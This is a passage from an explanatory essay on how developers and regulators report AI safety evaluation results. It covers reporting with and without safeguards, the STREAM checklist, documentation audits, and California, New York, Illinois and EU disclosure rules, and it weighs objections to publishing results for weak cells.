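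A related proposal is to report results both before and after safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that each result answers a different question. Tests without safeguards measure the harm a model could do if someone got past them. Tests with safeguards measure how well they work. The researchers, from the safety organisation FAR.AI, illustrated this with four older models:

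| Model | Accuracy on questions about dangerous chemistry | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

The last three models look much the same on compliance, but o1 knows considerably more, so its safety depends more on its safeguards holding and on nobody stealing the model's files. Bowen and colleagues didn't have access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated knowledge from questions mild enough for the models to answer. They describe their risk thresholds as arbitrary, but the argument for reporting both compliance and knowledge doesn't depend on the exact figures. It is strongest for open-weight models, whose filters are optional.

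### What developers publish

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that accompany a model and give its results for different groups of people and for their intersections. Developers still publish documents under that name or as "system cards". *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) describes model cards as the most widely adopted reporting format, but found little consistency in the details they give about tests.

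They therefore wrote STREAM, a voluntary checklist for reporting tests of whether a model has knowledge useful for chemical or biological weapons. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied 23 of its criteria to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. At least one report fully met eight of the criteria, and at least one partly met another eight. None met the remaining seven, which included giving an example question, fully describing how the testers drew out the model's best performance, and stating what result would disprove the developer's conclusion.

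One omission in OpenAI's o3 report hid a real difference between o3 and its predecessor, o1. OpenAI stated which format of a virology troubleshooting test it used, but not how that choice might affect the comparison. Both models scored 59% on the version it used, in which the model picks one correct answer. These scores may have been close to the highest that version could register. The test's creators later recommended a harder version, in which the model must find all the correct answers, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

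The report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. Reports on tests of dangerous knowledge should therefore include human scores as well as the entries in the list above, because a score of 60% means little to a reader who doesn't know what a trained virologist would get.

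*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger audit of AI testing in general, covering about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the records lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the randomness or maximum length of the replies. The typical benchmark's record had only 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in.

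On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers' records contained none of the basic settings and outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them. Some of the missing details may exist in documents that the researchers' software did not collect. More worryingly, only 1.8% of pairs had results from more than one party, so for the rest nobody can see whether another organisation would have got a different result. In just over half of the 181 groups of results that came from several organisations, the results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold.

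### What the rules require

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on the most advanced models. California's law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires anyone who releases a new frontier model, defined by the computing power used to train it, to publish a transparency report, including the model's intended uses and supported languages. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

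A Swahili speaker could learn from such a report that a model supports Swahili, but not how safely it replies in Swahili. The report would not have to include Model B's worst cell either. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack. This definition excludes a chatbot that endangers people one at a time.

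New York's amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* reports that the transparency reports it requires are identical to California's. Illinois will require similar reports from 2028, as well as annual independent audits. The auditors will check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. A developer could pass such an audit and still publish a misleading average. California also passed two laws in September 2026 that set standards for independent AI auditors and create a registry of them, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

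The European Union requires more detail, but mostly in private disclosures to regulators. Its AI Act is binding, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with it. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce the underlying rules. Under the Code's safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers of the most advanced models give the EU's AI Office all test results relevant to large-scale risks. They must explain how they ran and scored each test and compare the risks with and without safeguards. They publish only a summary, and only if one is needed to assess or reduce those risks.

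Developers must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. If 4% of a model's replies were unsafe, five samples would include no unsafe reply about 82% of the time. The samples can show an official what a test is like, but not how often the model fails.

Under the Code, developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider others, including risks to public mental health, so a developer might report a weakness like Model B's, though nothing guarantees it.

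The table compares the disclosure list with STREAM, the Code's reports to the AI Office and California's transparency reports.

| Disclosure | STREAM (voluntary) | EU Code (voluntary route to binding duties) | California (binding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and safeguards | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Coverage and gaps | Partly | Partly | Languages supported, not languages tested |
| Items | Yes, per benchmark | Not explicitly | No |
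| Weights | No | No | No |
| Results with intervals | Yes, per benchmark | All relevant results; intervals optional | Summary of results |
| Worst cell | No | No | No |
| Over-refusal | No | No | No |
| Attempt budget | Partly | Partly | No |
| Judge and its error | Yes | How the developer scored the test | No |
| Ranks under other weights | No | No | No |
| Item-level data | One example | Five samples, more on request | No |

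The entries missing from all three columns mostly concern combining results. Their absence makes sense in rules on individual tests of catastrophic risk, since developers rarely average a bioweapons test with a bias test, but it leaves a gap for leaderboards and indices, which do average such different results. The three American laws apply to developers, so they don't cover a ranking published by a university or a testing company.

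Official guidance doesn't fill this gap either. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a voluntary draft on automated benchmark tests, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2026. One of the draft's three parts covers analysing and reporting results. The draft focuses on what models can do, although it notes that many of its practices also suit robustness tests. Researchers at Princeton University asked NIST to widen it to include reliability. A companion NIST document offers statistical models for expressing the uncertainty in benchmark results, with examples from 22 language models.

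In July 2026, an international network of government AI institutes issued guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) that excludes adversarial testing of safeguards and the interpretation of results, the two areas where composite safety scores most often mislead. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which gives Canadian government advice, starts with the purpose of the test and the setting in which people will use the results. This order is sensible because nobody can judge a composite score's weights without knowing whose decision they are meant to serve.

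### Objections to fuller disclosure

Developers work to tight release schedules, but most of the listed disclosures take little time, because testers already have the version number, the item counts and the results by cell in their files. Extra items for small cells and human checks on the judge take longer. For Model B, 240 human marks at two minutes each would take eight hours. Reuel and colleagues point out that forms which evaluators must fill in by hand duplicate work and have not caught on widely. Their own system gathers details automatically from existing sources and accepts partly completed records. The EU Code lets smaller companies give less detail.

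A second worry is that the number of figures will overwhelm readers. Reuel and colleagues' system shows the same records in two views, a plain-language summary by default and a research view with settings and scoring rules. The policy officials they interviewed wanted clear conclusions because they had little time to piece together technical details. An evaluation report could be layered the same way, with the total, worst cell and main gaps on the first page, a table of cells after it, and the item-level data in a file. The system's designers interviewed only 12 people and have yet to test its usability systematically, so it's unclear whether it helps readers make better decisions. Layering can also make details hard to find, as in the Fragile States Index, where the indicator scores come long after the totals.

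Developers could also choose breakdowns that make their models look better. If Model B's developer reported results by language alone, the Swahili figure would be 82%, the average of three cells at 98% and one at 34%. The lowest figure would also be 82% in a breakdown by harm alone or by wording alone. Each breakdown would look like honest disaggregation but hide most of the weakness in the 34% cell.

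Publishing the cells before testing makes this harder, as does releasing item-level data that others can regroup. Neither is common yet. None of the benchmark records that Reuel and colleagues collected linked to a preregistered plan. A developer could still register a convenient set of cells, so other people, ideally representatives of the intended users, should choose at least some of them.

It is reasonable to keep most test items private, as Gray Swan does, because developers can train on published ones. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, beginning with models that handle images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

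To help outsiders judge private items, Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single example, which would reveal a lot about a test while keeping nearly all of it private. The Opus 4 report, for instance, included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons but no example, so readers couldn't tell whether it tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. Testers can also publish each item's mark and cell without its text, and release the items themselves when they retire the test.

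Publishing results by cell will also encourage developers to train on the weak cells, which is mostly welcome. If Model B's developer responds by making the model safer for Swahili speakers who ask about self-harm, disclosure has worked, provided the next test uses new items.

The most serious objection to publishing a table of weak cells is that attackers could use it to choose their targets. This is a real danger for weapons, and there are several ways to limit it. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts details of biological safety tests into three levels. Developers would publish the methods in outline, example tasks, main findings and limitations. They would share detailed threat models and analysis within trusted networks, and keep specific vulnerabilities private. Under STREAM, a developer can withhold a sensitive detail from the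 public if it gives that detail to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that body. California lets developers redact information to protect public safety or trade secrets, but they must describe the kind of redaction and the reason for it, as far as they safely can, and must keep the unredacted version for five years.

Restricted annexes help only if someone independent reads them and can object. They also aren't justified for every harm. The weakness in Model B's worst cell endangers the model's own users, and hiding it would protect the developer's reputation much more than it would protect them. A developer might reasonably ask for a few weeks to fix the fault before publication. After that, publishing the figure would help a crisis line choosing a chatbot more than it would help an attacker.
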